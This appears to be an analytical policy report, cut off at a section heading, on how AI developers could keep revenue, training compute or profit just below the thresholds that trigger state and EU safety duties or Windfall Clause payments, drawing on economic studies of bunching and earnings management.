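# How AI companies could manipulate the measures that trigger safety duties and benefit-sharing

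## The triggers for AI obligations and what it means to manipulate one

Several governments now place safety duties on a company once it has trained an AI model with more than a certain amount of computation, and some add heavier duties once its yearly revenue passes a certain sum. Researchers have proposed a similar rule for profits, under which a company that grew immensely rich from AI would owe part of the money to everyone else. With a numerical threshold, a company can often tell in advance whether a rule applies to it, and a regulator need not argue case by case about which developers matter. But the threshold also gives the company a reason to keep its number below it. Companies in other industries have long managed their reported figures by choosing when to book a sale, where to report a profit and how to classify a product, and AI companies can hire the same accountants and lawyers.

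A trigger is a measure and a threshold that together switch on an obligation. For example, the measure might be annual revenue and the threshold $500 million. A safety trigger switches on safety duties such as testing, disclosure, incident reporting or a pause in development. Benefit-sharing is a duty or promise to pass part of the gains from AI to the public or to named beneficiaries. Revenue is what a company earns from its customers before subtracting costs, and profit is what remains afterward. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers on data until it performs well, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the developer uses to do this. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP, and lawmakers write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

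### The triggers in law and in draft

As of early December 2026, California and the European Union have such triggers in force. Those in New York and Illinois take effect in January, and several proposals are pending in Congress.

| Rule | Trigger | What it switches on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Short report on each model, incident reports | In force since January 1, 2026 |
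| | Also over $500 million revenue, with affiliates, in the preceding calendar year | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same two thresholds | Similar duties, plus a filing and a share of the regulator's costs for large developers | Enacted; effective January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same two thresholds | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | Enacted; effective January 1, 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 |
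| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, as a presumption the developer can rebut | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Over 10^26 operations and over $50 million revenue | Federal duties for frontier developers | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Over 10^26 operations | Report on each model, incident reports | Bill, since revised |
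| | Also over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Safety framework, yearly audit | |
| | Also over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending in 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | |
| Windfall Clause | Profit above a very high level | Giving away a share of the profit | Voluntary pledge, proposed in 2020 |

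California's law was the model for the other states' laws. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A frontier developer must also publish a report with each new model, but a company below the revenue threshold only has to include basic details such as the release date, languages, intended uses, and a way to contact the company.

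Most of the statute's substantive duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls or that share a controller with it. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

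The revenue threshold also affects penalties in New York. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents, though they do not face those penalties if they fail to. Illinois uses the same threshold for audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and bars any auditor with a financial stake in the company.

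None of these figures came from measuring danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, records that its backers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents. New York's original act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total, but the legislature later replaced this with California's revenue test. Revenue is a proxy for the means to carry out safety work, since SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to advise each year on whether "large frontier developer" still picks out developers that are "well-resourced". Compute is a proxy for what the model might be able to do.

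The European Union treats its threshold more openly as a stand-in for capability. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a model above 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows that its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. There is still dispute over whether 10^25 or 10^26 is the better threshold.

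The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, set a revenue floor of $50 million for frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The states use revenue only to identify the large ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a laboratory with ample capital and nothing to sell could therefore train frontier models and have no obligations under the draft. It would not have had to manipulate anything. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, removed the floor from the lowest tier and made development spending a second test for the higher ones. It counts that spending "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized", which suggests that the drafters expected some developers to try to lower the figure through accounting.

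*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that were under discussion but not yet law as of December 4: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal testing center enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow in capability, or on what goes into developing them. Developers would then have a reason to manage their capability scores as well as their financial accounts.

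Thresholds can change as well as measures, though not always in both directions. The July FRONTIER text would let the regulator raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the state's.

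Unlike everything else in the table, the Windfall Clause is a promise that a company would make in advance, and it binds only those who sign it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute designed it for benefit-sharing. The share of profit a company owes would rise as its profit grows relative to the world economy.

### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

A hypothetical company had $520 million of revenue last year and used 1.3×10^26 operations to develop its main model. In California it is a large frontier developer, with revenue $20 million above the cutoff. Its model used 13 times the European compute threshold. Under the July FRONTIER text, its revenue would pass the $50 million test, and whether it belonged in the middle tier would depend on its development spending over three years.

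Suppose its managers want next year's revenue to be $495 million. They could sell a small consulting business that has nothing to do with the model, which is avoidance, a lawful way to escape the rule. They could leave $25 million of invoices out of the total, which is evasion, an unlawful way. Or they could ask a few customers to take delivery of their software licenses in January instead of December. In this last case, every sale is real and correctly recorded, but the company escapes most of its safety duties for a year with the same model, the same staff and almost the same money as before.

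Legal scholars call this last kind of conduct avoision, which means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the idea to the EU AI Act and sets three tests for it. The conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against the law's intent, and make economic sense, for instance because it costs less than compliance. The delayed licenses pass these tests if getting the customers to agree costs little enough. The tests also help explain why a company might prefer avoision to complying or breaking the law. The paper cites estimates that compliance with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, and fines that reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. The compliance costs give a company a reason to escape the duty, and the fines give it a reason to do so legally.

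The test of intent is the hard one to apply, because legislatures seldom have a single intent. Yew and colleagues describe the EU Act as having two, to protect people and to promote innovation. California's lawmakers wrote that they wished to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They meant to allow a developer to stay small and train modest models, but not to train a frontier model and arrange to look small. A regulator who sees only a revenue figure of $495 million cannot tell which of these the developer has done.

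Yew and colleagues sort avoision into three tiers, according to how far into the law a company has already come:

- **Scope.** The company keeps its product outside the law altogether. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, and got plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.
- **Exemptions.** The law covers the activity, but the company fits itself into an exception. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.
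- **Categories.** The company accepts regulation and aims for a lighter class of it.

Their example for the category tier is Chrysler, which faced demanding requirements from the US Environmental Protection Agency for passenger cars and easier ones for light trucks. By their account, it designed a small vehicle for 2001 with a distance between the wheels that placed it among the trucks. The agency used wheel spacing only to tell one kind of vehicle from another, and Chrysler could change it without losing customers who wanted a car. California's two thresholds fall into different tiers of this scheme, because staying under 10^26 operations puts a developer outside the law's scope, while staying under $500 million puts it in a lighter category.

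Yew and colleagues acknowledged that there was little documentation so far of firms treating the EU Act this way, so they relied on precedents from other fields. They published in June 2025, two months before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply, when firms still had little to avoid. Their taxonomy is best read as a set of predictions. The precedents make these predictions plausible but cannot show how often AI companies will behave this way, and California's law, the oldest of the state laws, has been in force for only eleven months.

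### Three questions for any measure

Measures differ in how easily a company can change them. The example company needs to lose just under 4% of its revenue to reach $500 million, and it can try again every calendar year. To stay within 10^26 operations, it would have needed to use 23% less compute, a decision it could only have made before or during training. California's definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so the company cannot undo last year's run and can only dispute the count of operations.

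One test for manipulation is whether lowering the number also reduces the risk, or the gain, that it stands for. If a company trains its next model with less compute and gets a weaker model, it escapes the duty but also removes some of the danger, so there is little to object to. The Center for Data Innovation describes another method, distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one and keeps much of the stronger model's behavior at a fraction of the cost. The operation count falls, but the danger may hardly change. The same test applies to profit. A company that earns less because it cut its prices has passed some of the gain to its customers, but if it earns less because it paid a large fee to a sister company abroad, the gain stays within the corporate group.

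Outsiders can check some triggers more easily than others. Auditors already examine the revenue of any listed company, but the record of how many operations went into a model sits on the machines of the developer or of the firm that rents it computing power. California's statute therefore requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The department must also favor definitions that are simple and that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it. A capability test comes closer than a count of operations to measuring what the legislature feared, but it fits these aims poorly, because no developer can be sure of the score before the model exists, and the score depends on how hard the tester tries.

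## When it pays a firm to stay below a threshold

The example company gains from pushing its revenue below $500 million only if doing so costs less than complying with the duties it would escape. Thousands of people and firms face the same choice under tax and securities law, and economists have used their records to estimate how many deliberately stay below a threshold.

### The arithmetic of a notch

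A notch is a threshold at which the whole burden arrives at once. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) describes notches in tax law as places where a small change in behavior causes a jump in the tax owed. At a kink, only the rate changes, so the added burden grows gradually from zero. Income tax brackets are usually kinks, because the higher rate applies only to income above the line. California's revenue threshold is a notch, because the first dollar above $500 million triggers all of a large developer's duties.

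Suppose a large developer's duties cost $10 million a year and each extra dollar of revenue leaves 30 cents of profit (both figures are invented).

| Revenue if the company ignores the threshold | Profit on sales above $500 million | Gain or loss compared with stopping at $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $510 million | $3 million | −$7 million |
| $520 million | $6 million | −$4 million |
| $533 million | $10 million | About zero |
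| $550 million | $15 million | +$5 million |

At $520 million, the example company would be $4 million better off if it had turned customers away at $500 million. It breaks even about $33 million above the threshold ($10 million / 0.30). Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, call the gap between the threshold and the break-even point the dominated range, because anyone inside it would do better at the threshold. If the burden is a fixed sum ΔT and the firm keeps a share k of each extra dollar, the range is ΔT/k wide.

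Some firms beyond that range will stop at the threshold too, since a firm's last sales usually earn less than its earlier ones. If the margin fell steadily from 30 cents per dollar at $500 million to nothing at the firm's preferred size, the extra sales would earn 15 cents on average, and any firm that would otherwise reach less than about $567 million would gain by stopping. A kink has a much weaker effect. If the duties cost 5 cents for each dollar of revenue above $500 million, the example company would pay $1 million, keep $5 million of its extra profit and have no reason to stop.

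So far the company has stayed below the threshold by selling less. Economists call this a real response because the firm changes what it does, whereas in a reporting response it changes only how it records what it does. Asking customers to take delivery in January instead of December falls between the two, but it barely changes the business and costs far less than losing the sales. Suppose customers agree in return for a 2% discount. Delaying $20 million of sales then costs $400,000, while giving them up would cost $6 million in profit. At that discount, the company could delay up to $500 million of sales before the discounts cost more than the $10 million of duties they avoid, though it would run out of willing customers long before then.

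The postponed sales count toward the following year's revenue, so if the company's underlying revenue stays at $520 million, it has to postpone $40 million of sales in the second year and $100 million in the fifth. The discounts in the fifth year cost $2 million, which is still much less than the duties would cost.

A fast-growing company gains much less from staying below the threshold. If the example company doubles in size every year, it will have $1.04 billion of revenue next year, and stopping at $500 million would mean giving up $162 million of profit to save $10 million. Postponing sales would keep it below the threshold for one more year at most. A company growing at that pace passes from $500 million to $533 million in about five weeks, so the chance that any of its calendar-year totals falls in that range is only about one in eleven. A company growing at 5% a year would take about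 16 months to pass through the same range.

### How economists measure bunching

If many firms stop at a threshold, there will be unusually many just below it and unusually few just above. Economists call the excess bunching. To measure it, they estimate how many firms would have been just below the threshold without the rule, based on firms too far from the threshold to be affected by it.

Kleven and Waseem used the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each bracket's rate applied to the taxpayer's whole income, so the tax bill jumped at every bracket line, creating a notch. They counted the taxpayers in each 100-rupee interval of income, excluded the intervals close to a line, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest to estimate how many taxpayers would be at each income without the notch. The surplus over the curve just below the line was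 the bunching, and the shortfall just above it showed where those taxpayers had come from.

Their main innovation was to study taxpayers inside the dominated range as well. Nobody who understood the tax and could adjust freely would choose an income there, so the people who remained must have been unaware of the notch, inattentive or unable to adjust. About 90% of wage earners and between 50% and 80% of the self-employed remained in the range. Taxpayers with more experience of filing were less likely to do so. If only one person in ten responds, the observed bunching is about a tenth of what it would be if everyone did.

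Kleven and Waseem could also use the Pakistani records to separate real responses from reporting responses, which is rarely possible. Employers report wages separately to the tax authority, which leaves wage earners little room to misstate them. Kleven and Waseem compared the bunching in those wages with the bunching in total taxable income and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. They also found relabeling: Pakistan taxed people more heavily when more than half of their income came from self-employment, and an unusually large number reported a share just under half. When a 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks, the bunching at the old notches disappeared, and there was no statistically significant bunching at the new kinks. This is one reason economists often recommend sliding scales.

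### What firms changed to stay small

In France, many labor laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how large firms would have been without those laws. It found that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. In the paper's model, managers of differing ability choose how many people to employ, so a firm with 49 employees is assumed to have really hired fewer people. That is plausible for many firms, but the data would also show 49 employees if a firm had moved some staff to a second company or miscounted them. The 2.3% figure is therefore better evidence of how strong the incentive was than of how firms responded to it.

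Researchers know more about how firms stay below a threshold in American securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess the internal controls behind their financial reports and have an outside auditor confirm the result. The regulator repeatedly postponed these duties for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) below $75 million. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted these companies from the outside auditor's review.

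Much of the cost of complying is fixed, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) notes, so it burdens small firms most. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 96 companies and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost the exemption, though it did not consider the sample representative. Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared firms on either side of the threshold and found that compliance lowered the market value of small firms on balance.

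*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) uses the float figures that companies reported from 1993 to 2015, with one observation per company per year. There was no detectable bunching at $75 million before the Act. From 2003 onward, there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 predicted by the smooth curve, an excess of about 13%. The curve implies roughly 125 observations per $1 million of float, so the excess equals the number normally found in a band about $1.2 million wide. This suggests that companies reduced their float by at most about $1.2 million to get below the threshold. Nearly all of the bunching occurred before 2010.

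A company can lower its float by reducing either its share price or the number of shares that outsiders hold. Under the law, only the float on the last day of the second fiscal quarter counts. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2007) looked for both methods in 6,946 yearly observations. They compared exempt companies with small companies that already had to comply, before and after the Act.

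Some of the changes they found affected the business itself. Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3% of their assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also paid cash to shareholders more often and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%. Other changes involved timing. In a sample of press releases, the share of bad news rose by 29 percentage points relative to the comparison group in the quarter when float was measured. Exempt companies were also about 5 percentage points less likely to report higher earnings in that quarter. Their earnings rebounded in the next quarter, as they would if managers had merely held profit back. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* (Nondorf, Singer and You) likewise found that firms near the threshold lowered their market value only temporarily.

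Studies disagree about the cuts in investment. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found bunching at $75 million and at two other float thresholds, $25 million and $700 million, but only in the years when rules applied there. Firms just below each threshold had more debt and higher payouts than firms just above it, and released more bad news in the measurement quarter, but their investment was not significantly different. Ewens and colleagues also doubt that managers could have used quarterly earnings to move the share price, since companies usually announce them after the measurement date. Gao and colleagues had already considered this point, and noted that share prices tend to anticipate earnings.

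The two studies compare different groups, so both could be right, but the evidence for changes in financing and timing is firmer than the evidence for lower investment. Dharmapala also describes a later study by Gao of 716 firms, in which those with higher expected compliance costs classified more of their shares as held by insiders, purely a reporting response. None of these studies gives a percentage split like the one for Pakistani wage earners.

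### Bunching below a revenue threshold

The closest parallel to California's trigger is a tax rule for multinational companies. Since 2016, many countries have required groups with more than €750 million of revenue in the previous year to report their revenue, profit, tax and staff in each country to tax authorities. Both rules apply based on the whole group's revenue in the previous year, and both mainly require disclosure.

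*The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) followed 8,542 companies from before the reporting rule to 2018 and compared how many had revenue just under its threshold. By 2018, the number just under it was over 20% higher than in the earlier years. The published version of this part of the work, *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting* (Hugger, 2024), estimated the excess at 0.276 with a standard error of 0.101, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The bunching was stronger among privately owned companies and those that had avoided tax more aggressively, as one would expect if the reports are costly to the companies that file them. A similar test by another researcher found nothing significant. Hugger attributes this to the test covering too wide a range of revenue, since companies gathered close to the threshold.

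Hugger's data do not show how the companies kept their revenue down. Writing for the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy, Hugger called the 20% figure a likely lower bound, because the data leave out companies that split up and companies that used leeway in the definition of revenue. The revenue of HTC, the Taiwanese electronics maker, fell from 233% of the threshold to 93% after it sold much of its business to Google in 2017, though it may well have had other reasons to sell.

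Ewens and colleagues studied a rule that had both a float limit and a revenue limit of about $1 billion. They focused on the float limit because they considered revenue much harder to manipulate. Hugger's results suggest that firms can still keep their revenue just below a limit, at least if they are large groups with sales in many countries.

### What bunching reveals about cost

Companies may bunch only modestly below a threshold even when the duties above it are expensive. Dharmapala takes the small excess of companies just below $75 million as a reason to doubt claims of a heavy burden, but Ewens and colleagues, using the same kind of data, estimate that the rules they studied cost a total of 4.1% of the median public company's market value. To estimate the cost of the duties from the number of companies that bunch, an economist has to know what it costs a company to stay below the threshold.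 Ewens and colleagues assume that companies do so by carrying more debt than they would like, and they use the cost of that extra debt to estimate the cost of the duties.

The notch formula's estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the last company willing to move cuts its float by $1.2 million and loses 30 cents for each dollar, the rule must cost it about $360,000. If it loses 2 cents for each dollar, the rule costs it only $24,000, yet the bunching would look identical. Dharmapala acknowledges that a lack of bunching is also ambiguous, because it can mean that compliance is cheap or that avoidance is expensive.

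### From thousands of firms to a few AI developers

No one could run these studies on frontier AI developers, because there are too few of them. Suppose that, without the law, two of them would have revenue just under $500 million in some year. An excess of 13% would then be about a quarter of a company, and the 20% excess at the €750 million threshold would be less than half of one. Neither a third developer just below the threshold nor an absence of developers there would show whether developers were responding to it.

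Growth is the best reason to expect less avoidance than in the older cases. A developer whose sales double every year is unlikely to end a calendar year near the threshold, and it would have to give up far more than the duties cost to stay there. Investors also discourage avoidance if they value a company by its sales. At ten times revenue, reporting $20 million less would lower the company's valuation by $200 million. But this mainly discourages real responses, such as selling less. A company that has only postponed some deliveries can show investors the signed contracts and lose little of its valuation. The managers whom Gao and colleagues studied were also apparently willing to lower their own company's share price, as long as the effect was brief.

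The amount at stake could have the opposite effect. Section 404 compliance could approach 3% of revenue for small companies, according to industry figures that Gao and colleagues cite, so $10 million is a reasonable guess for a developer with $500 million in revenue. A duty that delays a release could cost much more. Losing a month's revenue would cost the example company about $13 million in profit. If the duties cost $100 million a year, the dominated range would run from $500 million to about $833 million, and even a fast-growing company would have a fair chance of landing in it.

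A frontier developer is also unlikely to overlook a threshold the way the Pakistani wage earners overlooked the notch, because it has lawyers who read the statute and accountants who forecast the year's revenue months ahead. Staying below the threshold is still not worthwhile if it would lose the firm more than it saves.

The incentive to stay below a threshold is probably strongest for a developer about to cross it for the first time. Ewens and colleagues found that regulatory costs discouraged private companies from going public but did little to make public companies go private, perhaps because part of the cost is a one-time expense. In GAO's sample, too, audit fees generally leveled off after the first year. Once the example company has written its safety framework and hired people to maintain it, dropping below $500 million saves less than never crossing would have.

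Even a one-year delay by such a company could matter to the public, because developers often release several models in a year, and a developer that kept one year's revenue under the threshold would avoid the heavier duties for the next. The older studies give good reason to expect that some firms in this position will look for ways to stay under the threshold, and that they will prefer methods that do not change the business. Those studies cannot be used to estimate how often AI developers will do this, because the costs, growth and decision-makers differ from those of the firms studied.

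A regulator who suspects a particular developer would need evidence from inside that company. Gao and colleagues saw earnings dip in the measurement quarter and recover in the next, so the regulator could look for sales that fall in December and jump in January, late-year changes to contract delivery dates, and discounts for customers who agreed to wait.

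## Profit: timing, depreciation and reinvestment

None of the AI laws now in force uses profit as a trigger, but benefit-sharing proposals do, because profit is what a company has left to share. Profit depends partly on the company's forecasts, such as how long its chips will last and whether it will lose a lawsuit, so the company would report a different profit if it changed those forecasts.

### The Windfall Clause formula

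*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) defines profit as income before income taxes and measures it against gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The thresholds therefore rise as the world economy grows. The profit figure would come from the company's consolidated accounts, which treat a parent and the companies it controls as one, and a body such as the World Bank would supply the figure for world output. The brackets work like those of an income tax and are only illustrative.

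| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that bracket the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profit is a share p of world output, with p between 1% and 10%, owes 0.009% + 20% × (p − 1%) of world output. A company at 2% owes 0.209% of world output, about a tenth of its profit. In an example set in 2060, a company with $5 trillion of profit in a $268 trillion world economy owes about $488 billion.

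In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, whose profits reached the second bracket. Apple and Alphabet have since reached it too. Each reported about $120 billion of pre-tax profit for 2024, when the bracket began at roughly $111 billion, or 0.1% of world output. If they had signed the clause, each would have owed around $100 million. The 20% bracket began at about $1.1 trillion, far more than any company has earned in a year.

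The formula has kinks but no notches because O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a signatory always to keep more when it earned more. They warned that a company might otherwise hold down its profit, for example by "making unnecessary capital expenditures".

The jump in the rate from 1% to 20% still gives a company a reason to move profit between years. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a signatory earns $1.8 trillion one year and $600 billion the next. It owes about $131 billion for the first year and $5 billion for the second. If it can report $1.2 trillion in each year instead, it owes about $22 billion in total, saving $114 billion on the same $2.4 trillion of profit.

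O'Keefe and colleagues expected some signatories to look for a way out. A shorter version of the proposal, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, lists "strategic accounting practices" among the legal methods. The 2020 report examines three schemes in detail:

- A signatory might assign profit to a related company that never signed. Consolidated accounts and a clause that covers subsidiaries would block much of this.
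- It might pay the money out as dividends before meeting its obligation. Company law allows dividends only out of what remains after liabilities, and a legally binding pledge is a liability.
- It might sell its AI business to a company that had not signed. The sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose unless the buyer paid at least what the business was worth to the seller. The beneficiaries would then receive as much as before, or more.

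The last answer assumes an unrelated buyer and a fair price. All three schemes move profit out of the company. A company can instead keep the profit and report it in a later year by changing its accounting estimates.

### Where judgment enters the accounts

A company that buys chips pays for them at once, but its accountants spread the cost over the years it expects to use them. This yearly charge, called depreciation, is one of many accruals, the adjustments that separate reported profit from the cash a business brings in, and most accruals are based on estimates.

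Provisions leave companies some choice over timing. Under US rules, a company must record the cost of a lawsuit once a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount, even if it hasn't paid anything yet. A cautious legal department will reach that point earlier than an optimistic one. Write-offs also leave room for choice. If a company decides that its older chips have lost $12 billion in value, this year's profit falls by $12 billion, and depreciation in later years is lower by a total of $12 billion.

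Paying employees in shares or options lowers profit even though no cash leaves the company. Accountants value the award on the day the company grants it and spread that value over the period the employee must stay. For options, they must assume how much the share price will fluctuate, and if the company is unlisted, they must also estimate the share price itself.

Accounting rules determine when a company deducts research and development costs from its profit. US rules generally require it to expense these costs, which means deducting them in full in the year it spends the money. International rules treat research the same way, but they require a company to capitalize development costs once a project meets certain tests, including technical feasibility and probable future benefits. The company then records the spending as an asset and deducts it gradually. Suppose a company spends $10 billion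 on research and $20 billion on development that meets these tests and has a five-year life. Under US rules, its first-year profit falls by the full $30 billion. Under international rules, it falls by $14 billion, which is the research cost plus a fifth of the development cost. A benefit-sharing pledge that did not specify the accounting rules would leave a signatory some freedom to choose between these figures.

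Auditors limit how far a company can push its estimates. They would object to a two-year life for chips that the company plans to run for six, and knowingly recording a false life would be evasion. But if a company's engineers give honest estimates ranging from four years to six, it may lawfully choose four. Choosing four to stay below a trigger is avoision.

### A $75 billion trigger

The example company's revenue of $520 million is less than 0.5% of the profit at which Windfall Clause payments begin, so this illustration uses a far larger company. Suppose this larger company has promised to give away 10% of any annual profit above $75 billion. It has annual revenue of $200 billion and annual cash costs of $80 billion, and it has just bought chips for $240 billion.

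| $ billion in the first year | Six-year chip life | Four-year chip life | Four-year life and $30 billion more research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cash costs | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Depreciation | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Additional research | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Profit before tax | 80 | 60 | 30 |

The company has the same chips, customers and cash in the first two columns, but it owes $500 million if it depreciates the chips over six years and nothing if it depreciates them over four.

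Large technology companies disagree about how long such equipment lasts. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. It expected the change to cut that year's operating profit by about $700 million. In the same month, Meta lengthened the assumed life of certain servers and network equipment to five and a half years and expected its depreciation to fall by $2.9 billion. Neither company faced a profit trigger. The company in the table would report a profit of $72 billion, below the trigger, if it used Amazon's five years, and $76.4 billion, above the trigger, if it used Meta's five and a half.

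A shorter depreciation life, however, only delays profit and doesn't reduce the total. With a six-year life, the company reports $80 billion every year, or $480 billion in all. With a four-year life, it reports $60 billion a year for four years and then, with nothing left to depreciate, $120 billion a year for two, which is also $480 billion. The company ends up paying more with the shorter life. With the six-year life, it would pay $500 million a year, a total of $3 billion. With the four-year life, it would pay nothing for four years and then $4.5 billion in each of the last two, a total of $9 billion. A company that pays only on profit above a threshold pays least on a given total when its profit is steady.

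In practice, the company would keep buying chips, and growth in those purchases can delay the end of the timing advantage. Suppose its purchases grow by half every year and reach $100 billion this year, and it charges a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase. Depreciation this year would be about $60 billion with a four-year life and about $46 billion with a six-year life. The gap widens every year for as long as purchases grow at that rate. Once purchases level off, yearly depreciation eventually equals yearly purchases under either life, and the advantage disappears.

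Delay still benefits the company. It can use the money in the meantime, and a pledge might expire, or the company might fail, before the postponed profit appears. If profit triggered a safety duty, the company would also have gone four years without that duty.

### Profit that a company reinvests

The third column of the table shows a stronger method, which is to spend more on research. Under US rules, each extra dollar of research reduces that year's profit by a full dollar, while a dollar spent on chips with a four-year life reduces it by at most 25 cents. The company can repeat the spending every year. The profit need not reappear later unless the research brings in more revenue, which the company can also reinvest. In the fifth and sixth years, when the original chips no longer add depreciation, the company would need to spend at least $45 billion a year on additional research to keep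 its profit at or below $75 billion.

This spending leaves the company with better models, more data and more experienced staff, unlike a fee to an outside supplier. Most of that value never appears as an asset in the company's accounts. Shareholders can still profit from it by selling their shares at a higher price, even if the company never reports the gain.

Reinvesting profit is a real change in behavior, and often a desirable one. O'Keefe and colleagues did not want the Windfall Clause to push a signatory's reinvestment unacceptably low, because that could harm both the company and economic growth. But they also wanted to discourage spending whose only purpose is to lower profit. Accounts record a promising research program and a pointless one in the same way, so the formula has to deter waste through its rates.

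Low rates without notches do this fairly well. If the company owes 10% of its profit above the trigger, an extra dollar of research saves it 10 cents, so the research must be worth at least 90 cents to justify the spending (leaving ordinary taxes aside). The threshold would be 80 cents in the Windfall Clause's 20% bracket and only 50 cents in the 50% bracket. A notch, such as a lump sum of $4 billion owed once profit crosses $75 billion, would do much worse. A company with $80 billion of profit could avoid the charge by spending $5 billion on research, and would come out ahead if that research were worth more than $1 billion.

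Beneficiaries do not necessarily lose when a company reinvests. Suppose it puts $30 billion into research that earns 10% a year, and after ten years reports the resulting $78 billion as profit. At a rate of 20%, the beneficiaries receive about $15.6 billion instead of $6 billion at the start. The two amounts are equivalent if the beneficiaries could also have earned 10% a year. But this works only if the profit eventually appears, the pledge still binds the company, and the same rate still applies. In the meantime, the money is not available to people who lose their jobs to AI, whom the clause was partly meant to help.

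Companies with a windfall tend to reinvest it even when no trigger gives them a reason to. The oil price jumped when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and soon fell back, leaving oil producers with a one-time gain and no better investment opportunities than before. *The Allocation of Free Cash Flow* (Harford and Haushalter, 1998, preliminary draft) found that most of them used the money to expand. Companies whose managers owned more of the stock spent less on expansion, which suggests that some of the spending served managers better than shareholders. AI companies could therefore stay below a profit trigger for years without intending to avoid it.

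### Companies that wanted lower profits

Most research on earnings management, the practice of choosing estimates or business actions to reach a desired profit figure, is about companies that want to look more profitable. A few studies cover companies that could gain from looking less profitable, and these are more relevant to a profit trigger.

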